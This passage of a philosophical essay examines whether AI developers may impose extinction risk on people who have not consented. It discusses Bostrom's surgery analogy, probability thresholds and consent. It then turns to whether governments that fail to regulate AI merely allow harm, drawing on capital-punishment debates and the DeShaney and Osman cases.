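The blogger Nicholas Decker uses examples like these in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* to argue that people can hardly oppose AI on grounds of duty without hypocrisy. They risk other people's lives every day, so they can't reject AI just because it might kill people. They also have to discuss how likely that is, and Decker thinks that once they argue about which numbers to believe, they have "acceded to consequentialism".

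He is right that a risk of death doesn't settle the matter. Barbara Fried makes a similar point about accident law in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*. She argues that, among all the things we do that could hurt somebody, asking whether conduct harms others does not separate the good risks from the bad ones. People think it does because they judge the conduct after an accident has happened. A driver who hits a child and a driver who gets home safely may have driven the same way.

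People can argue about probabilities without becoming consequentialists. Suppose Anna thinks that killing one person is as hard to justify as letting ten die. She can let one person die for certain, or save him by doing something that has a 20% chance of killing somebody else. A consequentialist compares one death with a fifth of a death and takes the risk. Anna multiplies the fifth by ten, gets two, and refuses because two is more than one. She would take the risk if the chance of killing were only 5%, so she, like the consequentialist, needs to know the probability.

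In *The Paralysis Argument* (2019), William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen use a general version of this method, taken from the philosopher Seth Lazar. The agent ranks the possible outcomes by how strongly her moral reasons favour them, so "I killed one" can rank below "I let five die". She then weights each outcome by its probability. MacAskill and Mogensen see no reason why defenders of constraints should object.

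Decker might call Anna's view consequentialism with biased weights. The label matters less than the fact that her answer depends on who does the killing, which a consequentialist says is irrelevant. But Decker has shown that a critic who appeals to duty still has to estimate the danger. If the chance that the next model kills anybody is one in a trillion, Anna's constraint gives her no better case against building it than against running a bus service.

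### How much risk is too much

No single probability threshold for ignoring dangers can work for harms of every size, though setting one is the easiest way to permit driving. MacAskill and Mogensen give a counterexample to such a threshold. You are about to press a button that will bring you a modest benefit and has a chance, just under the threshold, of killing one person. Then you learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people instead. You should obviously think again. The limit for a danger to everybody has to be much lower than the limit for a danger to one pedestrian, unless the gain is also much greater.

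In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers a one in a million chance that a new model kills all eight billion people. The expected number of deaths is 8,000, which he thinks is an awful lot for a single product. He doesn't treat that figure as decisive, because decision theorists have never agreed on whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He would not worry at all about a chance of one in 10³⁰, since crossing a street probably carries a greater risk of setting off a global catastrophe.

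Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would not halt AI development if it had less than a 2% chance of ending in human extinction. Aaronson calls this threshold his "Faust parameter". He argues that plenty of other things could wipe us out and that AI might save us from them.

Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If OpenAI is allowed to take a 2% risk with one model, it can presumably take another 2% risk with the next, and so can its competitors. After 35 releases, the chance that humanity had survived them all would be 0.98^35, or about 49%. This assumes that the dangers are independent, and the total risk grows more slowly if the models share a single flaw. In either case, Aaronson's number was for AI development as a whole, so a company can't claim the full 2% for itself.

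Aaronson can decide how much risk of death he would accept for the sake of AI, but he can't decide that for a stranger in Lagos.

### Risks that people exchange

Drivers endanger one another, and nearly everyone gets something in return. Even people who never drive have their food delivered by lorry and can call an ambulance. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, made this idea a general test in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He starts from each person's right not to be exposed to risk by others, and argues that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

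This explains why we may drive but may not race through a village at night for fun, but it applies less clearly to frontier AI. A farmer who has never used a chatbot poses no danger to the engineers whose model might kill him, so they are not exchanging risks as two drivers do. He might still gain from the system through cheaper medicines or better harvests. Whether he gains enough depends partly on politics. A government could tax AI companies and spend the money on people like him, or it could leave nearly all the profits to shareholders while everyone bears the risk.

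Suppose he does gain enough. People are normally free to turn down a good bargain, and nobody has offered him the choice.

### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström asks his readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest relatives as it approaches a canal bridge that has started to rise for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, but there is a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no.

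Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman in August 2025, when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5, and thinks three differences gave Altman more reason for restraint. Nobody had a reliable estimate of the probability that GPT-5 would cause a catastrophe. The possible benefits and harms were both vastly greater than in the taxi. The driver asked his passengers, while Altman had asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives might be at risk.

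The taxi analogy seems right about the missing estimate and the missing permission. It is less clear that it fits the stakes, because five minutes is a trivial gain compared with a cure for cancer. A passenger having a heart attack might tell the driver to jump. So the taxi is a good analogy for AI only if we lose little by waiting, which Häggström's opponents deny. GPT-5's release without catastrophe doesn't show that Häggström was wrong to worry, since a driver who takes a 1% risk usually lands safely.

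If all the passengers in the story agree to the risk, the driver may still be foolish, but he no longer wrongs them in the same way. Doctors rely on this principle when they ask patients for informed consent, which means telling them about the dangers and letting them refuse.

Häggström admits that informed consent is hard to extend to a technology that affects everyone. If each person had a veto, one objector could block any large project, and the technical progress that has made people richer would stop. If people don't have a veto, the arrangement isn't informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", as he quotes Hansson. He therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He later asked for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

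A majority can't consent on behalf of the minority. If 70% of the passengers on a bus want it to jump the bridge, the other 30% have still not agreed, and on Quinn's view of rights they keep their say over their own bodies however badly the others want to jump. A vote may still help justify imposing a risk on people who haven't agreed to it. Most of us think parliaments may set speed limits, even knowing that a higher limit will kill more people, because somebody has to set one and everybody had a say. A company that decides alone lacks this justification.

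### The operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that our position is more like that of a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation than that of someone playing Russian roulette, the comparison some critics of AI development make. The patient may die during surgery, but the disease will kill him without it, whereas a healthy man who plays roulette risks a life he would otherwise keep. Disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill 170,000 people every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths.

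His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, roughly the difference between global life expectancy and the median age. If superintelligence goes well, Bostrom assumes that medicine keeps everyone as unlikely to die as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country now. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and someone who faced that risk for ever would live another 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Call the probability of that *x*. Launching raises life expectancy if

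(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − *x* > 0.029, so *x* must be below about 97%. A patient who cared only about his life expectancy should accept the operation even if it killed 19 out of 20 people.

The answer depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If success only raised the remaining 40 years to 60, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, so *x* would have to be below one third. Bostrom allows for life to become better as well as longer. If it became twice as good, each year after a successful launch would count double, and the limit in the 60-year case would rise to two thirds.

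The limit also depends on whether distant years of life count as much as near ones. In later models Bostrom discounts future years at 3% a year. With that discount in the simple model, 40 expected years are worth about 18 years now and 1,400 are worth about 33, so the limit drops from 97% to about 44%. He also observes that few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. Without the discount, his allowance for this reluctance, a figure from health economics, would lower the limit only to about 93%.

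Even 44% is far above the risk that most people would tolerate from a power station. Bostrom reaches that figure partly by counting only the interests of people alive today, and he says he has set aside the question of what would be best if we included everyone who might live later. For someone who cares about those future people, extinction involves a loss that the operation on a single patient does not.

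Decker also leaves them out, and he describes extinction as merely "the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". But every murder also brings forward a death that was going to happen. Decker adds that death does not matter to the dead. If this is true, it would weaken the case for hurrying to cure people as much as the case against killing them.

### Waiting for a better surgeon

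A heart patient can also postpone the operation in the hope that surgeons will get better at it. In his main models, Bostrom therefore asks when to launch superintelligence. Waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, but people die without it in the meantime. Under these models, launching as soon as possible is mostly best when the initial danger is low. A delay of a few years is usually best when the danger is higher, and never launching is best if the danger is extreme and researchers make almost no progress on safety. Very slow progress can also favour an early launch, because waiting then adds little safety while people continue to die.

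These results overstate the loss from waiting. Bostrom assumes that everyone has the same constant chance of dying each year. For people to live another 40 years on average, that chance has to be one in 40, or 2.5%. But 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% today and 2.5% of people die during a year's delay, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe to below about 18%. If 0.8% die, cutting it to 19% is enough. Death rates rise as people age, so the error matters most for short delays, which are usually the optimal ones in his models.

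Bostrom says his analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations", because nobody controls the date of superintelligence and attempts to delay it could go wrong. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, or push the work into secret military programmes. Under many of the assumptions he considers, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly, then pause briefly before using it widely while researchers test the actual system.

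### Nobody signed the form

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient facing an operation, with AI developers presumably as the surgeons. In a hospital, the same person has the disease, bears the risk of the operation, gets the benefit and consents. But humanity is eight billion people, and some of them need the benefits of AI more than others do.

In the case where success adds 20 years, an 80-year-old who expects to live nine more years gains on average if the risk is below 69%, while a 20-year-old who expects to live sixty more gains only if it is below 25%. At a risk of 40%, the operation is a good bet for the 80-year-old and a bad one for the 20-year-old, and the surgeon can't operate on the older patient alone. Bostrom recognises this conflict. He says that, other things equal, people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier date, and that a society that gives priority to the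 worse off has a reason to hurry. But a surgeon may not operate on a healthy young person against her interests because an older patient needs the operation.

Frontier AI developers are exposed to the risk they impose on others, which gives them a reason to be careful, but they also expect to become very rich if they build the technology first.

Doctors sometimes operate without consent when a patient is unconscious and would die before they could ask him, but most people can be asked whether they accept the risks of AI. Decker believes that people now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, believes that an average person would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse was worth living to 1,000. Neither cites a survey, and a study that Bostrom's paper describes gives a reason not to guess what other people would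 accept. More than two thirds of the hospital patients in the study, all aged 80 or over, would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. The people who would have made decisions for them underestimated how unwilling they were to trade away time.

Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He thinks Bostrom also replaces what people want with what would be good for them. For example, many people want humanity to continue after they are dead, and Bostrom's calculation ignores this. An enthusiast could answer that people are confused and would agree with the calculation if they thought harder. Häggström calls that paternalism and rejects it when the risk is a 95% chance of killing everybody. He also suspects that the restriction to existing people lets Bostrom publish a case for speed and then, when someone objects, use the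 excuse that he was only exploring one point of view.

Bostrom has answered similar objections from other critics in an online discussion of the paper. He said he would not argue that this point of view is correct or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, represented in what he calls a "moral parliament", so its implications are worth working out. He pointed out that his earlier papers worked out the opposite view, which counts all possible future people, and that governments in practice act more as if they cared about their present citizens. He also replied that while some people want their children to live long and happy lives, others want the same for their parents, which favours an earlier launch.

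These are reasonable answers to the complaint about future generations. Philosophers often work through the consequences of a single assumption, and Häggström is a little unfair to describe the paper as mostly in favour of rushing ahead when it so often recommends a pause. The answers are weaker against the complaint about consent. A surgeon who operates on a man after he has refused wrongs him, even if the operation is in his interest and succeeds. Likewise, proving that a launch would lengthen people's lives doesn't give anyone the authority to launch.

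Bostrom's defender can reply that a heart patient who refuses an operation affects mainly himself, while a healthy woman who refuses superintelligence also refuses it for the dying man, who may want it desperately and has not consented to waiting. Whatever happens, somebody will face a danger they did not choose. Anyone who gives weight to the distinction between doing and allowing harm will usually put the woman's claim first, since she asks only that others not endanger her, while the dying man asks for their help. He could compare himself to the patient of the surgeon held at gunpoint, but only if the surgeon was entitled to operate.

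MacAskill and Mogensen discuss a case, adapted from Frances Kamm, in which a community is thinking of buying an ambulance with an onboard AI. If someone is in the way and stopping would lead to the deaths of a greater number of patients inside, the AI will disable the brakes. Everyone is equally likely to need the ambulance or to be in front of it, so buying it improves everyone's chances of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong for the community to run such a service. If they are right, even an AI launch that raised everyone's life expectancy could violate a moral constraint. Their verdict would be harder to accept if every resident had understood how the brakes worked and voted for them, which suggests that consent can help justify imposing a risk even when expected benefit alone is not enough.

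### Harm that nobody can foresee

MacAskill and Mogensen introduced the ambulance example in *The Paralysis Argument*, the journal version of which came out in 2021. They argue that anyone who accepts the usual constraint on doing harm ought to do as little as possible for the rest of her life. They mean this as a reductio, an argument that discredits an assumption by drawing something absurd from it.

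One argument begins with a drive to the supermarket. The car slows some people down by a moment and speeds others up. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so who is born. That person will delay other people in turn, and the changes multiply. About 100 people die in car crashes in the United States every day, so over the centuries some people will die in crashes that would not have happened if the driver had stayed at home, and others will live because the driver went out.

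MacAskill and Mogensen use a pair of enchanted dice in a sealed box to argue against the natural thought that the deaths and the rescues cancel out. You get a dollar if you shake the box, but a low roll will save somebody's life and a high roll will kill somebody, and you have no idea how many sides the dice have. Most people who accept a constraint on doing harm will say that you must not shake the box, because a chance of saving one person doesn't make up for a chance of killing another. Suppose killing counts twice as heavily as saving and the odds are even. The chance of saving somebody then counts for a half and the chance of killing somebody counts for minus one, which adds up to minus a half, so shaking the box is wrong. Driving to the supermarket is like shaking the box repeatedly, for groceries instead of a dollar. Staying at home mostly means allowing things to happen, so by the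 same reasoning you should stay at home.

MacAskill and Mogensen use the case of an arms trader to answer the objection that these distant deaths aren't the driver's doing because other people's choices come in between. The trader can sell weapons to a brutal dictator, who will use them to murder civilians and will buy them from a competitor if the trader refuses. They think the trader should refuse, and that the natural explanation is that selling would make him an active party to the murders. They attribute any hesitation to say that he killed anyone to how people use the word. The case also bears on the misuse of AI models, most clearly when a developer knows what a particular customer intends. It is less clear how it applies to a company that sells to millions of people, nearly all of them harmless.

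If the argument worked, it would condemn both building AI and banning it, because training a model and passing a law both change who meets whom and when. Developers and officials would both have to stay at home, leaving no one to build AI or enforce a ban. Neither side can therefore use the argument against the other. The objection that a new model will have effects no one can foresee also applies to passing a law or going to the supermarket.

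MacAskill and Mogensen's own solution is to keep the constraint and accept a very demanding duty to help. They suggest that we can escape paralysis by choosing actions that aim to improve the very long-term future, since the good those actions might do could outweigh the harm. An AI company and a campaign for a ban could both claim to be doing this, so the two sides would then be arguing about a period they know even less about.

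### Whose risk goes up

In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Charlotte Unruh (2023) defends a less drastic reply. She argues that if an action doesn't increase anyone's risk of suffering harm *ex ante*, that is, before anyone knows how it will turn out, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against merely allowing it.

The drive to the supermarket then causes no special problem. It will lead to someone's death in 2190, but for any particular person it is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one. Because it raises no one's risk, the driver has no more reason to stay at home than to go. If she drives home drunk, she does raise the risk to the people on her road, and the constraint applies in full. This fits our ordinary view of driving much better than paralysis does.

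The special ambulance is a problem for her view. Since it lowers everybody's risk of dying, her view seems to remove the special objection to buying it, but MacAskill and Mogensen think the objection still holds. She might distinguish buying the ambulance from using it, because when it is about to hit a particular pedestrian, his risk of dying has risen to nearly 100%. But the community knew when it bought the ambulance that this would happen to somebody, so she would still have to explain why that knowledge doesn't count against the purchase.

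On Unruh's view, a developer can't defend a dangerous model by saying that everything has unforeseeable effects. If the developer's tests suggest that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, releasing it foreseeably raises people's risk. Bostrom's operation is harder to classify. A launch with a 10% chance of killing everyone raises a healthy woman's risk of dying this year, but may lower her risk of dying in the next fifty. Someone who considers only her whole life might say that her risk of harm has gone down. But a patient who had never agreed to the operation might reasonably want the surgeon to consider her risk of dying this year as well.

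A ban can also foreseeably raise people's risk. If it delays a drug for a disease a man already has, he is more likely to die of the disease than he would have been without the ban. So Unruh's reply does not excuse the official the way it excuses the woman driving to the supermarket. Whether the official harms the man or allows him to be harmed still depends on how the state is connected to his death.

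## Whether a government can merely allow

An argument that began in a dispute over the death penalty would deny governments the defence that they merely allowed a harm. Ministers who passed no laws on frontier AI might offer that defence if a model later killed people, because the developer may have done harm but they would seem only to have failed to prevent it.

### Two packages of policies

In the early 2000s several statistical studies suggested that executions deter murder, and one put the effect at 18 murders prevented per execution. Many opponents of the death penalty think the figure doesn't matter, because an execution is something the state does, while a murder it fails to deter is only an omission. Sunstein and Vermeule (2005), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, think this rests on a mistake about governments. They don't vouch for the studies, which other scholars have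 attacked, but ask what would follow if the studies were right. Their argument runs like this:

1. Governments always choose among policies for regulating other people. Keeping an old law is as much a choice as passing a new one.
2. A policy without the death penalty is therefore one of the options a government can pick, rather than a failure to act.
3. Even if someone insists on calling it an omission, the reasons for judging omissions leniently apply to private people and lose their force for officials.
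4. Governments have a duty to protect people from violence, and their own rules affect how much violence there is, so their omissions can be seriously wrong.
5. Most philosophers who believe in constraints think they give way when enough lives are at stake, and 18 lives for one is plausibly enough.
6. So if executions save that many lives, governments must keep the death penalty available.

To support the first two premises, Sunstein and Vermeule imagine a government choosing between two packages of policies. Package A includes prison sentences and programmes to stop prisoners reoffending, and package B adds the death penalty. Some package will be in force whatever the government does, and if A leads to more murders, officials who keep A have chosen more murders. They also imagine an absolute monarch who has defined murder, set the limits of self-defence and fixed the penalties. When her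 subjects start killing one another, she says that as a private person she would rather not get involved. Nobody would take this seriously, because her own rules helped to determine how many people die.

One of their examples from civil law is closer to AI. A homeowner sues a factory over its smoke, and the court rules for the factory. That ruling gives the factory a right to pollute, so the court hasn't stayed out of the quarrel.

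For the third premise, Sunstein and Vermeule consider three reasons for being lenient about omissions. People who injure others usually have worse characters than people who fail to help. A general duty to help would take over private lives in a way that a duty not to harm does not. And assessing everyone's failures to help would overwhelm a legal system. These reasons do little to excuse a minister's omissions, since she can hardly complain that citizens violate her liberty when they ask her to enforce the law against rape.

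These three reasons leave out the person harmed. Quinn defended the constraint by arguing that without it, a person's body in effect belongs to the community. Governments act for the community, so his argument seems to apply to them more than to anyone else.

Package A might be the ordinary law of contract, negligence and computer crime, and package B the same law plus a licence that AI developers need before they train their largest models. A minister who keeps A has made a choice, so she can't say she did nothing if a model kills someone. Moving to B is also a choice, and some patients may die because it delays a medicine. If the distinction between doing and allowing fails for governments, she must give those deaths the same weight as deaths caused by a model. Sunstein and Vermeule say that rejecting the distinction only begins the analysis. A government that builds a large highway knows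 that some of the workers will die, and whether it should build depends on what the highway is worth. Their argument therefore removes an excuse for leaving developers alone, but it gives no reason to think that B is better than A.

### Being active and doing harm

Carol Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, agrees that governments have special moral duties, but she objects that Sunstein and Vermeule apply an insight about civil regulation to criminal justice. To do so, they must give up the distinction between acts and omissions, and also the one between killing on purpose and doing something reckless, or even something one knows will lead to deaths. She finds giving up the second distinction much less convincing. Executions are also punishments, and a punishment can be unjust in ways that differ from the general wrongness of killing. Steiker says their argument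 can't explain why a state shouldn't use penalties more brutal than death, or harm an offender's innocent relatives, if that would deter enough crime. *Killing in Good Conscience*, another reply, similarly objects that the same logic would justify other injustices by the state.

Steiker's reply does little to defend a government that ignores AI, because licensing a dangerous industry is civil regulation, where she accepts the premise about governments. Her point about punishment does matter if a state enforces an AI ban with prison sentences. For example, the state may not jail the sister of a researcher who trains a model in secret, no matter how many secret training runs that would deter.

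Adam Hosein (2014), in *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, goes further and defends the distinction between doing and allowing for governments in general. He thinks Sunstein and Vermeule attack the wrong distinction, because their packages show that a government is active whichever it chooses, which isn't the same as doing harm. A driver whose car has mounted the pavement and is heading for a pedestrian has to turn the wheel to avoid killing him, but that doesn't make killing him any less wrong. Similarly, a state may need inspectors and courts to keep its officers from torturing prisoners, but when an officer tortures someone, the state has still done it. The state is active under both packages, but it executes people only under package B.

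Even so, fewer people would have died if the government had chosen the other package. Hosein answers that fewer would also have died if the driver had run over the trapped man on the road to the beach, yet the driver who refuses hasn't killed the five who drown.

A critic might say that governments are too deeply involved in everything to be compared with one driver. Even a rise in the cigarette tax leads some people to change jobs or move, which eventually affects who gets murdered. Hosein replies that the decisions of banks, churches and sports clubs have such effects too. If he accidentally trips a woman at an airport, and she misses her flight and is murdered while waiting for another, he says he hasn't killed her, because the murderer chose to do that. Hosein thinks people share responsibility for someone else's wrong only when they are involved in particular ways, such as encouraging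 it or deliberately supplying the means. His example is the Sudanese government, which armed the Janjaweed militia for raids in Darfur.

On this view, a government that leaves AI developers alone allows the harm they do. Hosein accepts that the state has a special duty to protect its citizens, but denies that this duty makes failing to protect them as bad as harming them. A bodyguard violates her duty if she lets someone punch her employer, but she also violates it if she punches her employer herself. So if the duty to protect gives a state more reason to help people, it also gives the state more reason not to harm them, and Hosein concludes that the balance between the two stays the same.

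That conclusion needs a further assumption. Suppose killing one person normally counts for 10 and letting one person die counts for 1, so that an agent may kill one person only to save more than 10. If the duty to protect adds 5 to each, the numbers become 15 and 6, and the agent may now kill one to save three. The balance stays the same only if the duty multiplies both numbers by the same amount, which the bodyguard example doesn't show. Hosein's other example, that police may not kill a bystander to save a witness they have promised to protect, doesn't show it either, because killing one to save one is still forbidden when the numbers are 15 and 6.

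His better argument is that a government can't acquire a reason to harm one person by promising to protect another. A man who accepts theatre tickets in return for stabbing a stranger with a pen has no more reason to stab her than he had before, because her body wasn't his to trade. If that is right, the extra five doesn't count when the state is deciding whether to kill someone. A government could then have a much stronger duty than a stranger to act against dangerous developers, but no more right to harm innocent people in the process.

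### Guarding the laboratory

States also look less like bystanders because they stop people from protecting themselves. Suppose a woman is convinced that a laboratory's next training run will kill her. If she breaks in and smashes the chips, the police will arrest her. The government is then stopping her as well as failing to stop the laboratory. Hosein compares such restrictions with tying a man's hands while somebody else attacks him with a baseball bat. Whoever tied his hands seems to share the blame for his injuries.

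Hosein thinks the comparison fails because restrictions on self-help make everyone more secure, as long as the state enforces people's rights more consistently and impartially than they could themselves. This seems right in the case of the woman and the chips. She may be mistaken about the laboratory, and her neighbour may have similar fears about a vaccine factory. But the justification depends on the state protecting people. If it keeps them out of a dangerous plant but never inspects the plant, its claim to be making them safer is much weaker.

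The woman may not enter the laboratory because it belongs to someone else. Robert Hale (1923), in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, argued that a state coerces people when it protects property. He was criticising the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted governments to prevent violence and fraud, enforce contracts and mostly leave industry alone. Carver thought protecting property just meant preventing people from using force against owners. Hale pointed out that the law also forbids people to handle an owner's property peacefully.

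Someone who wants a particular bag of peanuts must pay the owner five cents or go without. No law forbids a worker with no money to eat, but property law forbids him to eat anyone else's food or to grow his own on anyone else's land. So he takes a job, and Hale says the law has coerced him into it. Workers also coerce their employers, in Hale's sense, when they get higher wages by threatening to leave. Contract law compels people to act too, since a court can make someone pay for simply failing to do what he promised.

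An AI company relies on such laws constantly. Courts enforce its contracts with suppliers and engineers, and the police keep strangers out of its data centres. Before Andreessen's willing buyer and willing seller meet, the state has used force, or the threat of it, to settle what each of them owns. So an official who shuts down a laboratory isn't the first to use force. Hale's argument shows that there is no natural state of affairs that a government could preserve by leaving AI alone.

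Hale's argument doesn't prove that a criminal ban on training is no worse than a rule of contract law. He warned that "to call an act coercive is not by any means to condemn it". He thought people often argued in a circle by disliking some form of pressure, labelling it coercion and then condemning it because it was coercive. But if nearly every law is coercive in his neutral sense, we can't use the word to identify which laws need a stronger justification.

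*Are Markets Coercive?*, a 2026 paper in the journal *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, shows that the neutral sense is of limited use. Hale's reasoning implies that someone who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the dying patient who needs it. The paper instead accepts that property restricts people's options, but judges each restriction by how important those options are, what alternatives people have left and how directly someone else controls them.

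By that standard, a criminal ban is usually more coercive than a contract rule. An engineer who breaks a confidentiality agreement may have to pay damages, but she could have refused to sign it. A ban applies to her whether she agrees or not, and she could go to prison for breaking it. Yet some ordinary rules of private law can burden people more than an AI ban would. If the state stopped twenty companies from training models above a certain size, their engineers could find other work, while the law of property could leave Hale's worker with nothing to eat.

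### What the state supplies

Governments also give AI developers a good deal of help. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. That month, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for large data centres and make federal land available for them. The Department of Energy then chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee, where companies could build data centres and the power plants to supply them. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export advanced chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, and began to consider applications case by case.

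Whether such help makes a state a participant in AI development depends on the kind of help. Providing roads and courts doesn't, because the state provides them to other businesses too. A department that buys chatbot subscriptions for its clerks does little more than any other customer. Setting aside federal land for AI data centres is closer to deliberately supplying the means, since officials choose the land for that purpose. A government that pays a company to develop new models for it is even more involved, because it has asked for the work.

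An export licence is different, because the state is lifting its own prohibition. In Foot's terms, the state enables whatever the buyer does with the chips. On McMahan's test, too, the state only allows any harm that follows, because the prohibition was its own and worked only while the state enforced it.

The state's reasons matter as well. Hosein argues that failing to prohibit something doesn't amount to authorising it, especially when the aim is to respect people's rights. This describes a government that leaves laboratories alone because it thinks engineers should be free to write software, but not one that refuses to slow them down because, as Trump said, "whoever wins AI wins". The second government wants the work to continue, as Quinn's passenger wanted the train to continue, although it has less control over the laboratories than he had over the train.

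A state can participate in development without sharing responsibility for any wrong. A city that gives land to a hospital takes part in running it, but nobody would call that complicity. A state's support for AI makes it complicit only if the developers' own conduct is wrong, for instance because they impose too much risk on people who haven't agreed to it. So pointing to federal land and contracts can't settle whether developers may build. But if they may not, the government that helped them shares responsibility.

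In Hosein's raft example, five people are drowning because a driver gave a villain the harpoon that punctured their raft. The driver has an especially strong duty to save them, but he still may not drive over the man on the road to reach them. The example suggests that a government that becomes complicit by supplying land and money for a dangerous model has a stronger duty to supervise it than a government that never got involved. The complicit government could also withdraw its support, which is easier to justify than a ban. The company might then find land elsewhere, but that would not excuse the government's part, just as Hans's availability did not excuse Franz.

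In September 2026 the US government tried a voluntary agreement that neither supplied nor restricted AI. Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that he would name someone to oversee it. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". On Hosein's view, if a company breaks the accord and people die, the government will have allowed those deaths, because it neither ordered the breach nor supplied the means for it. But the government could hardly say it had never thought controls were needed, since it signed an agreement about controls and auditors.

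### Joshua DeShaney and the Osman family

American and European courts have also disagreed about when a state is responsible for violence it failed to prevent.

Joshua DeShaney lived with his father in Winnebago County, Wisconsin. County social workers received several reports that his father was abusing him. They once had a hospital keep him for three days, then sent him home. A caseworker noted more injuries when she visited him there. In 1984, when Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. Joshua and his mother sued the county, arguing that it had deprived him of his liberty without due process of law.

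The Supreme Court ruled against them, six to three, in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989). It held that the due process clause protects people from the state and doesn't generally require the state to protect them from one another. A state must protect prisoners, because it has taken away their freedom to look after themselves. But the majority thought the county had played no part in creating the danger to Joshua and had not made him more vulnerable to it.

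Justice William Brennan disagreed. Wisconsin had set up a system in which doctors, neighbours and the police passed their suspicions to the county's social workers and could then reasonably think they had done their part. If the social workers did nothing, Joshua was worse off than he would have been without the system. Brennan was in effect saying that the state had stopped people who might otherwise have rescued him.

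*DeShaney* settles what people can claim under one clause of the Constitution, and the majority said that Wisconsin was free to make its officials liable under its own law. Sunstein and Vermeule think courts reject claims that the state failed to protect someone largely because judges have limited capacity to enforce them, and they see no reason to excuse those failures morally. Hosein distinguishes his view from the one people sometimes find in *DeShaney*, that states have no duty to help at all. He claims only that their duty not to harm is weightier. So a government can't use the case to show that it has no moral responsibility for what unregulated developers do.

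The case also doesn't clearly protect a state that helped create the danger. Since 1989, many lower courts have accepted claims from people whom officials' own actions put in greater danger. A government that provides land for a training run can't easily say it played no part in what the model does. But an ordinary member of the public would struggle to show that officials had endangered him in particular.

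European law starts from a different text, the European Convention on Human Rights, which says that everyone's right to life "shall be protected by law". This suggests that a state must do more than refrain from killing. In London in the 1980s, a teacher, Paul Paget-Lewis, became obsessed with one of his pupils, Ahmet Osman. The school and the family had been in touch with the police about his behaviour for months before he shot Ahmet and killed Ahmet's father.

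In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state can violate the right to life by failing to stop a killer. It does so if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life from someone else's criminal acts, and failed to take reasonable steps within their powers that might have averted the danger. The court said this duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities, and it found that the police had not violated the right to life in the Osmans' case.

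This test would apply if the police knew that a particular person was about to be attacked with the help of a chatbot. It fits the larger fears about AI badly, because a 2% chance that some future model kills everyone isn't an immediate risk to an identified person, and the developer might not have committed a crime.

A later case fits better. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip that buried nearby houses and killed 39 people. The court held that the right to life requires states to regulate dangerous activities, including by licensing and supervising them. That sounds much like package B. But experts had warned the Turkish authorities about this tip in a report two years before the explosion. Nobody can give a government such a specific warning about a model that doesn't exist yet, though developers' tests of an existing model might provide one nearly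 as specific.

Even under the European rule, killing someone is harder to justify than failing to protect him. If the police shoot a man, the state must show that the force was absolutely necessary, but if they fail to stop a gunman, it is enough that they took reasonable steps. European judges therefore hold that a state may not stand by while people kill one another, without accepting Sunstein and Vermeule's view that the distinction between doing and allowing fails for governments.

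The Convention binds Britain. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026), in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. A week earlier, the government's update on AI had listed no bill on frontier models. The committee consists of MPs and peers rather than judges, so its call doesn't establish that Britain has violated anybody's rights. Ministers could reply that existing laws on computer crime, data protection and product safety protect people well enough, but to be convincing they would have to show which dangers from frontier models those laws prevent.

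## What experiments show about judgments of doing and allowing

People who distrust AI companies tend to say that building frontier AI is the act that needs defending, and people who distrust regulators tend to say the same about banning it. Each group may have noticed something real about how harm comes about, or may have judged the companies or regulators first and then described their conduct to match. Psychological experiments help separate these explanations, although they involved runaway carts, vaccines and a tennis match rather than AI.

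### A disease that may kill 600 people

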